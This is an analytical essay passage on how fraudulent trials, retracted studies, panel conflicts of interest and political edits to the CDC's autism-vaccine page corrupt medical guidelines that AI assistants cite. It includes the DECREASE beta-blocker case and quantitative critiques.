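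American safety bodies soon endorsed the practice. According to *Quantity Over Quality*, the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality listed it among "clear opportunities for safety improvement", and the National Quality Forum put it on a list of 30 safe practices. Other organisations began using it as a measure of hospital quality.

Later trials were less favourable. In POISE (Perioperative Ischemic Evaluation), a trial of more than 8,000 patients reported in 2008, the beta-blocker metoprolol prevented heart attacks but increased deaths and strokes. The European Society of Cardiology issued its guideline a year later. Its panel combined all the trials and found no overall effect on deaths but fewer non-fatal heart attacks, according to NEJM's *European Heart Guidelines Based on Disgraced Research* (2013). The panel gave beta-blockers a Class I recommendation for patients with coronary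 disease having high-risk surgery.

Poldermans chaired that panel. Cole and Francis add that the guideline's first three authors had also co-authored all six DECREASE studies. Even without payment from a drug company, they had a professional stake in how the panel judged the evidence. After Erasmus dismissed Poldermans, the society replied in *Dismissal of Professor Don Poldermans from the Erasmus Medical Center NL* that its guidelines are "the result of a group discussion and not of an individual position". Outsiders can't check how that discussion went. An unnamed source in the society told Cole and Francis that panel members sign an agreement to keep it secret.

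### From exposure to downgrade

Erasmus dismissed Poldermans for research misconduct in November 2011. Cole and Francis report that the university's investigators found no documents showing that any patient in DECREASE IV had been prescribed a beta-blocker, and that the committee that supposedly judged the outcomes was fictitious. Poldermans admitted misconduct but denied fraud. According to Retraction Watch (2012), he blamed gaps in the data on water damage and on files that the university had thrown away.

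The investigators left out DECREASE I because it was more than ten years old. When Erasmus later examined it, most of the written documentation was missing. Retraction Watch's *Wide differences in the memories* (2014) reports that a committee concluded in July 2014 that it could neither confirm nor dispel doubts about the trial's integrity. Cole and Francis found warning signs in the published papers themselves. One table implies that a patient had minus one heart attack, and Cole and Francis consider the patients' heart rates too uniform to be biologically plausible.

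The society said in November 2011 that it was looking into the guideline but was confident its guidelines rested on reliable data. In March 2013 its board scheduled a new version for the summer of 2014.

On 31 July 2013, a team at Imperial College London that included Cole and Francis published a meta-analysis of nine trials that excluded the DECREASE trials. In the beta-blocker group, 162 of 5,264 patients died within 30 days or before leaving hospital, compared with 129 of 5,265 on placebo, or about six more deaths per 1,000 patients. The pooled risk of death was 27% higher with beta-blockers (relative risk 1.27, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.60).

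The following month, the European society and its two American counterparts advised doctors not to start the drugs routinely and to decide case by case (the European society's *Joint Statement*). The guideline's own recommendation stayed in Class I for a year after the meta-analysis. On 1 August 2014, the society lowered it to Class IIb, a weak recommendation. Cole and Francis argued for Class III, which is advice against a treatment.

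### How strong the evidence of harm is

The first objection to the meta-analysis is that POISE dominates it. An independent committee examined this objection for the American guideline in *Perioperative Beta Blockade in Noncardiac Surgery* (Wijeysundera, Duncan and colleagues, 2014), a review of 16 randomised trials. A relative risk above 1 means more deaths with beta-blockers.

| Trials | Relative risk of death (95% confidence interval) |
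|---|---|
| DECREASE I and IV | 0.42 (0.15–1.22) |
| All other trials | 1.30 (1.03–1.63) |
| POISE alone | 1.33 (1.03–1.73) |
| Trials other than DECREASE and POISE | 1.17 (0.70–1.94) |

Like POISE, the smaller trials suggest more deaths, but on their own they are compatible with anything from a 30% reduction to a near doubling. The case for harm therefore depends heavily on POISE. The case for fewer deaths is weaker still, because only the two DECREASE trials suggested a large reduction.

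Critics also argued that the POISE investigators had used too much metoprolol. Steven Cohn, a physician who commented on the NEJM article, calculated that patients could receive 400 milligrams within 24 to 36 hours of surgery. Cole and Francis reply that POISE used a slow-release form that the body absorbs less completely, so its daily dose of 100 to 200 milligrams was roughly equivalent to a conventional one. They add that it slowed the heart by 7 beats a minute, compared with 11 to 13 in DECREASE I. Their reply is a good defense of the daily dose, but it does not address the larger amount that Cohn says patients could receive around the operation.

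Others thought the drugs might be safe if doctors started them earlier and raised the dose gradually. The European Society of Cardiology's *Beta Blockers and Perioperative Care* (2014) called for a proper trial of this approach. Apart from the two DECREASE trials, every randomised trial that Wijeysundera and colleagues found started patients on the drug a day or less before surgery. Without DECREASE, there was too little evidence to tell whether an earlier start helps or harms.

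Estimates of the death toll are much less certain. The Imperial team calculated that the guideline might have caused up to 10,000 deaths in Britain, where surgeons perform 2.5 million relevant operations a year. In January 2014 Cole and Francis extended the calculation to Europe in an article for the society's own journal. They multiplied 40 million operations a year by a death rate of 1.9% and by 0.27/1.27, the share of deaths among treated patients that the drug would have caused. This gives about 160,000 deaths a year, or 800,000 over five years.

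The journal removed the article within about 48 hours because it had not gone through peer review, according to Retraction Watch's *Quickest withdrawal ever?* (2014). A reader there objected that many operations are minor and many patients are at low risk, so the true figure could be ten times smaller. The formula also assumes that every patient received the drug. With the lower limit of the confidence interval, 1.01, it gives only about 7,500 deaths a year. Cole and Francis replied that their method came from the DECREASE researchers' own publications and that other estimates were possible. The calculation shows how large the harm might have been, but it is not a count of deaths.

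Doctors still face a trade-off with the corrected evidence. *Beta-blocker efficacy across different cardiovascular indications*, a later review of meta-analyses, cites figures that imply about 139 fewer heart attacks, 47 more deaths and 28 more strokes per 10,000 patients treated.

### How DECREASE I stayed in the revised guideline

The panel for the 2014 guideline stated that it had excluded the DECREASE trials. Cole and Francis checked the guideline's references and found that the meta-analyses the panel cited still included DECREASE I.

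For example, the panel wrote that five studies of high-risk surgery found a benefit. In the meta-analysis it cited, four of those five had neutral results and the fifth was DECREASE I. The panel also mentioned a benefit in six studies that adjusted the dose to reach a target heart rate. Four of those six recorded no deaths or heart attacks, so all of these events in the comparison came from DECREASE I or DECREASE IV.

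A reader could easily miss this because each document cites only the one before it. The original paper describes the patients, the treatment and the people who judged the outcomes. In a meta-analysis, the trial becomes one row with an estimate and a standard error, and a fabricated trial gets as much weight as an honest one of the same precision. A panel that cites the meta-analysis may report only the pooled result, and an AI system that cites the panel's guideline adds one more step. To find the faulty trial, a doctor has to open the guideline's references, identify the studies in each pooled estimate and look up what has happened to each study since.

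By Cole and Francis's count, DECREASE I contributed less than 1% of the published data from randomised trials. That share would hardly affect an average across all patients, but panels also need to advise on particular groups. Each time they narrow the question, fewer trials remain and a single bad one has more effect on the result.

### What happened when researchers removed retracted trials

The VITALITY study measured how often retracted trials change the results of meta-analyses. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, started with 1,330 retracted randomised trials and found 847 systematic reviews that had pooled their data. They then recalculated 3,902 meta-analyses from these reviews, first with the original data, to check that they could reproduce the published results, and then without the retracted trials.

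| Change after removing retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Gained or lost statistical significance | 16.0% (14.2–17.9) |
| Size of effect changed by more than half | 15.7% (13.5–17.9) |
| Direction of effect changed | 8.4% (6.8–10.1) |
| Both direction and significance changed | 3.9% (2.5–5.2) |

These percentages apply only to meta-analyses that contained a retracted trial, so they don't measure how often meta-analyses in general are wrong. A change in significance can be trivial, because a result that moves from just below the usual threshold to just above it gives a doctor little reason to change treatment. A change in direction is usually more serious, but it can also be trivial if the effect was close to zero in both calculations.

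Xu and colleagues then looked for guidelines that had used the worst-affected reviews. In these 68 reviews, removing the retracted trials either changed both the direction and the significance of a result, or reversed a result that stayed significant. They found 157 English-language guideline documents that had used evidence from these reviews, including 89 clinical guidelines. Most of the others were consensus or position statements.

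One example is droperidol, a drug against nausea after surgery. A 2006 review pooled eight trials on whether it causes dizziness and found a relative risk of 1.01, practically no difference from placebo. Journals later retracted all eight trials, leaving no evidence on the question. A 2014 guideline from an American society for anaesthesia in day surgery cited the review and called the safety of anti-nausea drugs "well established" because of "valid meta-analyses". Fraud has been a particular problem in this field. According to *Integrity and trust in anesthesiology research*, the anaesthesiologist Yoshitaka Fujii fabricated data in more than 160 papers on nausea after surgery over two decades.

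### Why small meta-analyses suffer most

Suppose that every honest trial of a drug finds an odds ratio for death of 1.10, which means slight harm, and that one fabricated trial reports 0.50. If all the trials are equally precise, the pooled result is the plain average of the logarithms of their odds ratios. With *k* trials in total, the pooled odds ratio is therefore

exp{[(*k* − 1) × ln 1.10 + ln 0.50] / *k*}.

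With two honest trials and the fabricated one, this comes to 0.85, so the drug seems to save lives. With 19 honest trials it is 1.06, close to the honest result. The fabricated trial reverses the direction of the result when there are seven or fewer honest ones.

Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in real reviews. The odds that removing retracted trials would change the direction of an effect were 2.6 times as high in a meta-analysis of ten studies as in one of 20 or more. In the typical affected meta-analysis, one study in six had been retracted. In 5% of affected meta-analyses, every study had been retracted.

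Results on side effects changed direction in 11.6% of cases, compared with 8.0% for results on benefits. Side effects are often rare and fewer trials report them, so there is less reliable data to outweigh a bad trial. A doctor using an AI system may therefore need to scrutinize a reassuring statement about a drug's safety more closely than a statement that the drug works.

### What the counts do not settle

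He, Zhai and Zhang (2025), in *Nuancing the Interpretation of the Impact of Retracted Trials*, object that these counts treat all outcomes alike. They argue that a distorted result on deaths should count for more than a distorted laboratory result. They also point out that a panel can cite a distorted review without giving distorted advice, because it also weighs other evidence and patients' values.

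Xu and colleagues' examples support both points. In a review of fertility drugs, removing one retracted trial reversed the result for the number of ovarian follicles, which matters much less to patients than having a baby. In the 2006 review of anti-nausea drugs, removing retracted trials also reversed a comparison of droperidol with another drug, but the guideline panel had not used that result.

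Xu and colleagues write that one retracted trial affects about three reviews, and that each affected review reaches almost three guidelines. Multiplying these averages would not show that a typical retracted trial reaches nine guidelines, because only 312 of the 1,330 trials entered any of the meta-analyses, and the researchers traced guidelines only for the 68 most distorted reviews. Dividing 157 documents by 68 reviews also gives 2.3 per review, somewhat less than three.

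A smaller study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* (Graña Possamai and colleagues, 2025) looked at 50 reviews in leading general medical journals. According to a summary by CRESS, the French research centre where part of the team works, 11% of 166 meta-analyses gained or lost statistical significance when the retracted studies were removed, and the estimated effect changed in size by at least half in 19%. The new estimate stayed within the original confidence interval 96% of the time, but this is limited reassurance because a wide interval can include both benefit and harm.

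The same team found that seven of the 50 reviews (14%) would have needed a clinically different message in their abstract. This is probably the most useful figure for AI systems, since many readers and search tools see only the abstract.

### Retracted papers that guidelines still cite

Panels also cite retracted papers directly. In *Retracted Publications Referenced in Clinical Guidelines*, Besançon, Cabanac and Weber-Boer compared the reference lists of 20,553 guidelines with a database of retractions. They found that 487 guidelines, about 2.4%, cited at least one of 319 retracted publications. In 107 of these, the panel cited a paper more than five years after its retraction.

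Besançon and colleagues then read a sample of 42 citations. Only two criticized the paper and none mentioned the retraction, although the researchers could not find a retraction notice for four of the papers. Some citations supported a recommendation and others only gave background, so 2.4% is not the share of guidelines with wrong advice.

Reviewers and panels could have avoided some of these citations by checking whether each paper had been retracted. In the VITALITY study, 38% of the reviews appeared after a journal had retracted at least one of their trials. The other 62% came out before any retraction, when a search for retraction notices would have found nothing. Reviewers and panels therefore need to repeat the check after publication, which they can do with the software covered in the later discussion of curation.

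Retractions can also come very late. Most retractions of the anaesthesiologist Joachim Boldt's papers date from 2011, but journals were still retracting others more than a decade later. One of those later retracted, a 2009 article, had received 62 of its 72 citations since 2011, according to Retraction Watch's *Now, 240*.

Some doubtful papers are never retracted. According to Knight Science Journalism, the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published DECREASE I, decided not to retract two of Poldermans's papers and added an editor's note instead. By February 2014, journals had retracted only one of his papers. A study that counts retractions, like VITALITY, would have missed the beta-blocker case then.

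### A thought experiment with an AI assistant

Suppose an AI assistant like today's had existed in January 2014 and could cite only the European guideline. A doctor asks whether to start a beta-blocker in a patient with coronary disease who is about to have major surgery on an artery. The assistant finds the relevant passage and answers yes. It adds that this is a Class I recommendation and links to the guideline.

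The answer would pass any check that it matches its source. It would omit that Erasmus had dismissed the panel's chairman, that the largest trial had found more deaths, and that the society itself had advised against routine use five months earlier. Four more assistants that used the guideline would give the same answer.

An assistant that used the American guideline might have given the doctor a reason to hesitate, because that guideline recommended the drugs less strongly. Access to the original trials would also have helped, but only if the assistant had weighed them properly. It could have found POISE and the 2013 meta-analysis, but it could also have found DECREASE I in a leading journal, with a far more impressive result and no retraction notice.

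Suppose the operator loads the new guideline in August 2014, and the doctor asks whether its advice still depends on the DECREASE trials. The assistant finds the panel's statement that it excluded them and answers no. That answer is wrong, but to find this out the assistant would have to open the meta-analyses in the reference list and check which trials supplied the data on deaths and heart attacks.

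## Conflicts of interest on guideline panels

Don Poldermans had a professional stake in the European beta-blocker advice because he had run the trials behind it. Many other panel members have a financial stake because they accept speaking fees, consulting fees or research money from companies whose products they assess. Such ties don't prove bias, and an expert who has them may well be right about the company's drug. But if ties do influence panels, they probably push many of them in the same direction, and an AI system cannot remove this shared bias by comparing several guidelines.

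### Why more guidelines do not cancel a shared bias

Suppose *n* panels each estimate how much good a drug does on balance. Every estimate contains the same bias *b* and an independent random error with standard deviation *σ*. The expected squared error of their average is

*b*² + *σ*²/*n*.

Adding more guidelines shrinks the second term but doesn't change the first. If the bias differs between panels, *b* is the average bias, so a reader learns more from adding a panel without ties than from adding one with the usual ties.

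Extra guidelines can even make the majority more likely to be wrong. Suppose a drug does slightly more harm than good, and each panel has a 30% chance of recommending it by mistake. A majority of five independent panels will recommend it 16% of the time, and a majority of 25 only 2% of the time. If ties to the manufacturer raise each panel's chance to 60%, the majority will recommend it 68% of the time with five panels and 85% with 25. This is Condorcet's jury theorem in reverse, because each panel is now more likely to be wrong than right.

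In *Ensuring the integrity of clinical practice guidelines* (2013), Lenzer, Hoffman and colleagues explained why they expect financial bias to run in one direction. Experts' personal preferences differ, so one doctor's fondness for surgery may offset another's dislike of it, but companies all want people to use their products. Companies sponsor most research, unfavourable results often stay unpublished, and companies also fund networks of lobbyists, patient groups and medical writers. Payments from rival companies might partly cancel out when a panel chooses between two drugs, but both companies gain if the panel advises doctors to treat more people.

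### How common ties to industry are

The usual starting point is *Prevalence of financial conflicts of interest among panel members* (Neuman, Korenstein and colleagues, 2011), a study of diabetes and cholesterol guidelines that national organisations in the United States and Canada published between 2000 and 2010. (This is Jennifer Neuman, not the Neuman who tracked cardiology recommendations.) Neuman and colleagues checked whether the 288 members of 14 panels had received payments from makers of relevant drugs. They read the declarations in each guideline, then searched medical papers and the web for undeclared ties.

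The study found that 150 panel members (52%) had a financial conflict, as did six of the 12 identified chairs. On government-sponsored panels, 16% of members had a conflict, compared with 69% on other panels. Of the 73 members who formally declared no conflict, eight had one.

The low government figure should be read with some caution, because four of the six government-sponsored guidelines published no declarations. When Neuman and colleagues compared only guidelines with declarations, the shares were 46% for government-sponsored guidelines and 72% for the others. At the time, seeing the declarations of US Preventive Services Task Force members required a freedom-of-information request. Twenty-three people sat on two of the panels, so even guidelines from different organisations were not always separate opinions.

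Newer American studies can use Open Payments, a federal database where companies must report what they pay doctors. *Financial conflicts of interest among US physician authors* (Mooghali, Glick and colleagues, 2023) examined the American physicians who wrote 2020 guidelines, one from each of 20 medical societies. Of 270 authors, 199 (73.7%) had received industry money in the previous three years, but only 37.4% had disclosed any. The 199 included 18 of the 22 chairs.

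These figures don't show that conflicts rose from 52% to 74% after 2011, because Mooghali and colleagues counted any payment from a drug or device company, even a meal, while the earlier study counted only conflicts involving makers of drugs for the disease in question. About 48% of the authors received general payments other than food and drink, such as consulting fees or travel. Authors who received any payment got a median total of $27,451 over three years, and four-fifths of the money paid to all authors was research funding paid through institutions.

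Only 26.7% of authors' disclosures matched the database, and nearly all of those correctly declared no ties. The test was strict, since it also counted as mismatches the disclosures that listed payments missing from the database. But 101 authors had declared no ties when companies had reported paying them. *Financial Disclosures Reported by Industry Among Authors* (Nguyen, Joly-Chevrier and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result for American eye-care guidelines, where 81 of 149 authors who declared nothing had payments on record.

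The share of guideline authors with financial conflicts of interest varies widely. In Japan, all 27 authors of the 2020 rheumatoid arthritis guideline had received personal payments from drug companies, totaling $3.68 million over five years, according to *Financial Conflicts of Interest Among the Authors of the Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Murayama, 2023). *Doctors' Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* cites a pooled figure of 45% for 14,764 guideline authors in 37 studies, with a range from 6% to 100%. The share depends heavily on who produces the guideline. *Conflicts of Interest among Authors of Clinical Practice Guidelines for Glycemic Control* compared diabetes guidelines and found that 94% of the American Diabetes Association's authors had financial ties, while the guideline from Britain's NICE disclosed none.

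### Whether conflicted panels recommend more

Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues (2020), in *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines*, pooled the research on whether these ties are associated with more favourable advice on drugs and devices. They found 21 studies and obtained unpublished data for 11. The studies covered guidelines, advisory committee reports (which advise regulators on whether to approve a product), opinion pieces such as editorials, and narrative reviews (which survey the literature without a systematic search). A relative risk above 1 means that documents with financial conflicts were more often favourable than those without.

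| Type of document | Number pooled | Relative risk of a favourable recommendation (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 86 | 1.26 (0.93–1.69) |
| Advisory committee reports | 629 | 1.20 (0.99–1.45) |
| Opinion pieces | 284 | 2.62 (0.91–7.55) |
| Narrative reviews | 457 | 1.20 (0.97–1.49) |
| All four together | 1,456 | 1.26 (1.09–1.44) |

For guidelines alone, the data are consistent with anything from a 7% lower to a 69% higher chance of a favourable recommendation when there are financial ties. The interval excludes no effect only when guidelines are pooled with other types of document. Nejstgaard and colleagues decided on that pooled analysis after seeing the data, and most of its precision comes from committee reports and narrative reviews. It supports the view that financial ties and favourable advice tend to go together in medical writing, but does not establish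 this for guidelines in particular.

The review also doesn't show that the ties caused the advice. Fifteen of the 21 studies were open to confounding because they compared documents about different drugs or different patients. The same pattern could appear without any bias if the maker of a promising new drug pays the leading experts in the field and panels recommend the drug because it works. And a favourable recommendation isn't necessarily wrong, so the figures can't be turned into an error rate.

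Other weaknesses could hide an effect. Eleven studies relied entirely on what authors had disclosed. Authors often leave payments out, so some of the supposedly unconflicted documents must have had conflicted authors, which would make the two groups look more alike. No study had data on whether a conflicted chair matters more than a conflicted ordinary member.

Individual committee members' votes are somewhat more informative, since members with and without financial conflicts can vote on the same product at the same meeting. Across 17,816 votes, members with conflicts were 14% more likely to vote for approval (relative risk 1.14, 95% confidence interval 1.07 to 1.21). But these votes concerned regulatory approval, and the studies pooled votes from many meetings.

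Even if the estimate of 1.26 for guidelines were right and entirely causal, the effect on a reader of one guideline would be modest. Nejstgaard and colleagues calculate that reading about nine conflicted guidelines instead of nine unconflicted ones would yield one extra favourable recommendation. The two figures imply that about 42% of unconflicted guidelines and 53% of conflicted ones were favourable. If those were a panel's chances of wrongly recommending a drug, the majority of 25 independent panels would be wrong about 21% of the time without conflicts and 62% of the time with them. A small bias matters most when the evidence is nearly balanced, as it is for aspirin, and could do little to change advice on defibrillation.

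One small experiment points the other way. The panel for a Japanese guideline on gout and high uric acid had 26 members, eight of whom could not vote on three questions about drug treatment because they had received between 500,000 and 5 million yen from companies. Hisatome, Hamada and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Recommendations Made by Committee Members*, asked the eight to vote anyway as a test. On kidney disease, both groups voted overwhelmingly for a conditional recommendation of the drugs. On heart failure, four of the eight members with ties recommended firmly against the drugs, compared with two of the 18 without. The eight knew that their votes would not count and that researchers would analyse them, so they had good reason to be strict. Some of the researchers also had drug company ties. The result shows that ties don't always produce favourable votes, but it is weak evidence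 of how these members would have voted if their votes had counted.

### Radiologists on breast screening panels

A panel member's specialty can create a conflict of interest even without payment from a company. Doctors tend to believe in the procedures they perform and may earn their living from them. *Author's specialty and conflicts of interest contribute to conflicting guidelines* (Norris, Burda and colleagues, 2012) examined 12 guidelines on whether women aged 40 to 49 at average risk should have routine mammograms. Five of the eight guidelines that recommended routine screening had a radiologist on the panel, and none of the other four did.

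Every panel with a radiologist recommended routine screening, as did three of the seven without one. Nejstgaard and colleagues estimated the relative risk at 2.10, with an interval of 0.92 to 4.77, which is too wide to rule out chance. Primary care physicians made up 38% of the authors on panels that recommended routine screening and 90% on panels that did not, a statistically significant difference.

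Even a firm association would be hard to interpret. Radiologists may persuade a panel because they see the cancers that screening finds, or because screening is their work. An organisation that already favours screening may also be more likely to invite them. Any bias need not always favour more treatment. *Cancer screening recommendations*, an international comparison, suggests that professional societies' interests may help explain more aggressive breast screening advice in the United States, but it also says that public bodies may be too conservative because they rely so heavily on randomised trials and modelling. A reader who consults both kinds of panel may at least notice the disagreement.

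### Whether to exclude experts with ties

Lenzer and colleagues want readers to be sceptical of a guideline if any panel member has a financial conflict. They think specialists in evidence-review methods should write guidelines with advice from specialists in the disease, the reverse of the usual arrangement. Torgerson, Wayant and colleagues (2022) go further in *Ten years later*, calling for a ban on conflicted guideline authors, but would let them advise without a vote where nobody else has the knowledge.

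Critics of excluding experts with conflicts of interest argue that the people who know a treatment best have usually worked with the companies that make it. *How Did CNBSS Influence Guidelines for So Long*, a critique of Canadian breast screening advice, objects to keeping screening specialists off panels. It argues that most Canadian specialists have long waiting lists and little to gain from more screening, and that questioning their motives is a way of avoiding their arguments. Other critics say readers should judge a guideline only by the quality of its evidence review, whoever wrote it.

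That last principle is sound for someone who can check the review. Lenzer and colleagues reply that most doctors have neither the time nor the training to do so, and that conflicts can affect which studies reviewers select and how they analyse them. People who write meta-analyses often have industry ties too. A doctor who reads a two-sentence AI answer is even less able to judge the review on its merits.

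Experts without ties were the majority on the government-sponsored panels in the 2011 study. Some fields may have few of them, but this finding weakens the claim that they can't be found.

However, excluding people with payments would not be enough, because a chair can still choose members who are known to agree. This practice, called panel stacking, can produce a one-sided panel with no financial ties. *Drivers of the opioid crisis* flagged six guidelines on opioid painkillers for panel stacking because fewer than 10% of their panel members had expertise in addiction. A sensible rule would let conflicted experts answer questions, leave the writing and voting to others, and include a check that the panel has people who disagree. This would reduce the risk but not remove it, because the conflicted experts could still sway the discussion.

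### The rules that guideline bodies apply

Many policies refer to standards that the US Institute of Medicine, now the National Academy of Medicine, published in 2011. Under these standards, organisations should keep people with financial conflicts off panels where possible. Otherwise, conflicted members should be a minority and should not vote, the chair should have no conflict, and companies should not fund the guideline directly. Torgerson and colleagues note that the standards are voluntary and nobody is penalised for ignoring them. Of the 20 American guidelines from 2020, only five had a panel on which authors with industry payments were a minority.

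Khabsa, Itani and colleagues (2026), in *Guideline organizations' guidance documents paper 5*, reviewed the published policies of 110 organisations. Only 43% of the conflict-of-interest policies specified that people with conflicts should stay out of discussions, and 43% specified that they should not vote. Just 10% described any process for verifying declarations. Most organisations accept outside funding, and 44% accept it from any source, including industry.

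In practice, panels treat similar ties very differently:

- The panel for a German eczema guideline, *Update of the evidence- and consensus-based S3 guideline on atopic dermatitis*, counted only the votes of members with no conflict or a low one, except on one chapter. A low conflict meant company-sponsored lectures or writing worth at most €1,500 a year.
- The American Society of Clinical Oncology requires a majority of members without conflicts, a policy it applied in *Secondary Prevention of Cervical Cancer*.
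- For *Diagnosis and Management of Infectious Encephalitis in Adults*, two European societies told members about each other's relevant interests before discussions and barred nobody from voting. Nobody extracted data from a study they had written.
- Four drug companies paid for *Clinical practice guideline for psoriasis management in Latin America*. The panel states that they had no influence on it, and a central review found no conflict that should limit anyone's part in decisions.

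The National Comprehensive Cancer Network, whose guidelines appear in OpenEvidence's answers, allows a panel member to receive up to $20,000 a year from one company and $50,000 in total, not counting research funding, meals and travel. In *Trends in enforcement of National Comprehensive Cancer Network financial conflict of interest*, Saririan, Bhamidipati and colleagues (2024) compared payments recorded in Open Payments with these limits and estimated that between 0.5% and about 6% of members exceeded them each year. Of the members who exceeded the limits in 2014 and 2015, 84% were still on the panel a year later. For 2017 to 2020, after researchers had drawn attention to the breaches, the figure was 47%, compared with 89% for members within the limits.

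Enforcement therefore seems to have improved, although some of the breaches may be errors in the database. It is unclear whether the advice improved as a result. *The Elephant in the Operating Room*, a commentary on payments to surgeons, notes that the effect of measures to manage conflicts in guidelines is unknown.

### What an AI answer leaves out

A doctor who opens a guideline can sometimes find out who wrote it and who paid them. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* examined 290 guidelines from 2012 and found disclosures for committee members in 51% and for the producing organisation in 1%. Xun, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A cross-sectional review of policies on conflicts of interest and funding*, found that all 54 handbooks with a policy on conflicts required members to disclose their interests, but only 28 covered publishing the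 disclosures. Some of those 28 called for publication on a website instead of in the guideline.

An AI system that uses retrieval can easily miss conflicts of interest even when panel members have disclosed them, because a question about treating eczema resembles the recommendation far more than it resembles a list of consulting fees. The full list of disclosures for the German eczema guideline is in a separate development report, and the list for the Latin American psoriasis guideline is in a supplement. If the operator has loaded only the main text of a guideline, the model can't retrieve its list.

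The doctor then can't tell whether a recommendation came from members without ties or from members whom the manufacturer pays. If the answer cites three guidelines, the doctor also can't see whether the same companies paid people on all three panels, which would make the guidelines' agreement weaker evidence than it looks.

Operators could restore some of this by storing a few facts with every recommendation: who funded the guideline, whether the chair had ties to the maker of the recommended product, and whether members with such ties voted. These details would help more than a long list of names. The assistant would also need to distinguish "the panel declared no conflicts" from "no declarations found", because many readers would assume that missing declarations meant no conflicts. For American doctors, the assistant could compare declarations with the Open Payments database, though it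 attributes some payments to the wrong person.

A disclosed conflict of interest is a reason to examine a guideline's advice more closely, but not to reject it. Cochrane's *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports*, a version of the 2020 review, suggests using guidelines by authors without financial conflicts where possible and reading others with caution. To follow that suggestion, an assistant could look for a panel with different ties, or none, before it presents agreement between guidelines as confirmation. Government-sponsored panels are often the obvious choice because they have fewer ties to industry, but they depend on governments, which can also pressure them.

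## Political control of a trusted source, and tampering

Industry money may bias a panel's judgement, but whoever controls a publication can rewrite its conclusions without persuading any panel. AI systems that rely on the publication will then repeat the new text as faithfully as the old. The clearest recent case is a web page of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

### What changed on the CDC's page

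Until 19 November 2025, the CDC's page on autism and vaccines began by saying that studies had found "no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism spectrum disorder". The CDC changed the opening that day, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *CDC replaces website on vaccines and autism with false and misleading statements*. The new version of *Autism and Vaccines* calls the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that studies "have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism". It also says health authorities have ignored studies that support a link.

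The old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", stayed, with an asterisk. According to a note at the bottom of the page, it remains because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate's health committee. The chair, Bill Cassidy, a physician, had cast the deciding vote to advance Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s appointment as health secretary. Kennedy had promised Cassidy not to remove such statements from the site, according to CIDRAP News' *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*.

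Kennedy told the *New York Times* that he had personally ordered the change. In CBS News' *CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines*, CDC officials said that political appointees in Kennedy's department devised the new text and told an employee in the acting CDC director's office to post it. Specialists at two of the agency's centres had always advised on such changes, but nobody consulted them this time.

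### The department's defence and the replies

A department spokesman called the edit "a common-sense update" in line with "gold standard science". On the page, the department invokes the Data Quality Act, which requires federal agencies to ensure the quality and objectivity of what they publish. It cites four expert reviews, from 1991 to 2021, that found too little evidence to decide whether vaccines containing a whooping cough component cause autism. The last two reviews add little independent evidence, since the 2014 review relied on the one from 2012 and the 2021 update found no new studies.

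The reviews describe a real gap in the research on some vaccines. But in the new opening the department rejects a statement about vaccines in general, and the evidence on the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is much better. The department acknowledges on the same page that reviewers found no association between that vaccine and autism, and that they rated the strength of the evidence as high. It then discounts the finding because the studies were observational.

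No study could meet the department's standard of ruling out the possibility. A very large study might find a relative risk of 1.00, with a confidence interval from 0.95 to 1.05. That result would make a 10% increase in risk very unlikely but couldn't exclude a 1% increase. Anyone could use the same argument to say that a link between autism and any other exposure, such as breakfast cereal, remains open.

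The department also cites a large Danish study of aluminium in vaccines, which reported no increased risk of neurodevelopmental disorders. The department picks out a result from the study's supplementary data, a 67% higher risk of Asperger's syndrome per milligram of aluminium among children born between 2007 and 2018. Someone who looks through 20 independent comparisons has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" result even if aluminium has no effect. A model that retrieves this page will find the claim accompanied by references and figures, which may make the claim more convincing than a bare assertion.

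Medical societies rejected the new text within days. The president of the American Academy of Pediatrics cited more than 40 high-quality studies of over 5.6 million people in seven countries. The Infectious Diseases Society of America called the change "reckless and harmful". Debra Houry, who had resigned as the CDC's chief medical officer that August, said she would not trust the agency's information on autism. Cassidy also objected. Children's Health Defense, the anti-vaccine group that Kennedy founded, celebrated the change as "the biggest health reversal of our lifetime".

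### How the new wording affected readers

The psychologist Robert Böhm and three colleagues tested the two wordings in an online experiment published in *Science* in April 2026. They divided 2,989 American adults into three groups. One group read the old statement, another read the new one, and the third read neither. According to CIDRAP News' *Words matter*, participants then rated their agreement, on a seven-point scale, with claims about vaccines and about their trust in scientists and the government.

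People shown the new statement thought side effects more likely and worried more about safety. The new statement tended to lower people's intention to get vaccinated, while the old one tended to raise it, whatever their politics, according to passages from the paper in Nautilus' *Vaccine Hesitancy in an Era of Misinformation* (2026). The new statement also made people trust the CDC less. The Bernhard Nocht Institute for Tropical Medicine's *Communication from the US health authority CDC undermines trust in vaccinations* adds that it increased support for styles of argument typical of science denial, such as selective citation and unrealistic demands for evidence.

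These effects may be small. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,000 people, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of an eighth of a standard deviation. Böhm and colleagues argue that even a modest decline in vaccination would matter if it lasted and affected the whole population. But their experiment measured intentions after one reading, and some people who say they are less willing will still get vaccinated. Repeated exposure, however, could make the effect larger than in the experiment.

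The University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) stresses that the study is not an argument against being open about uncertainty. The researchers want agencies to describe uncertainty in proportion to the evidence, document changes openly and, where possible, test new wording on readers first.

Few Americans noticed the edit at first. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,006 adults between 21 and 24 November 2025 and asked which statement was on the CDC's site. 20% correctly chose the new one, 19% chose the old one and half were unsure. AI answers could carry the new wording to many people who would never open the page.

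### Why trusting an institution by name is risky

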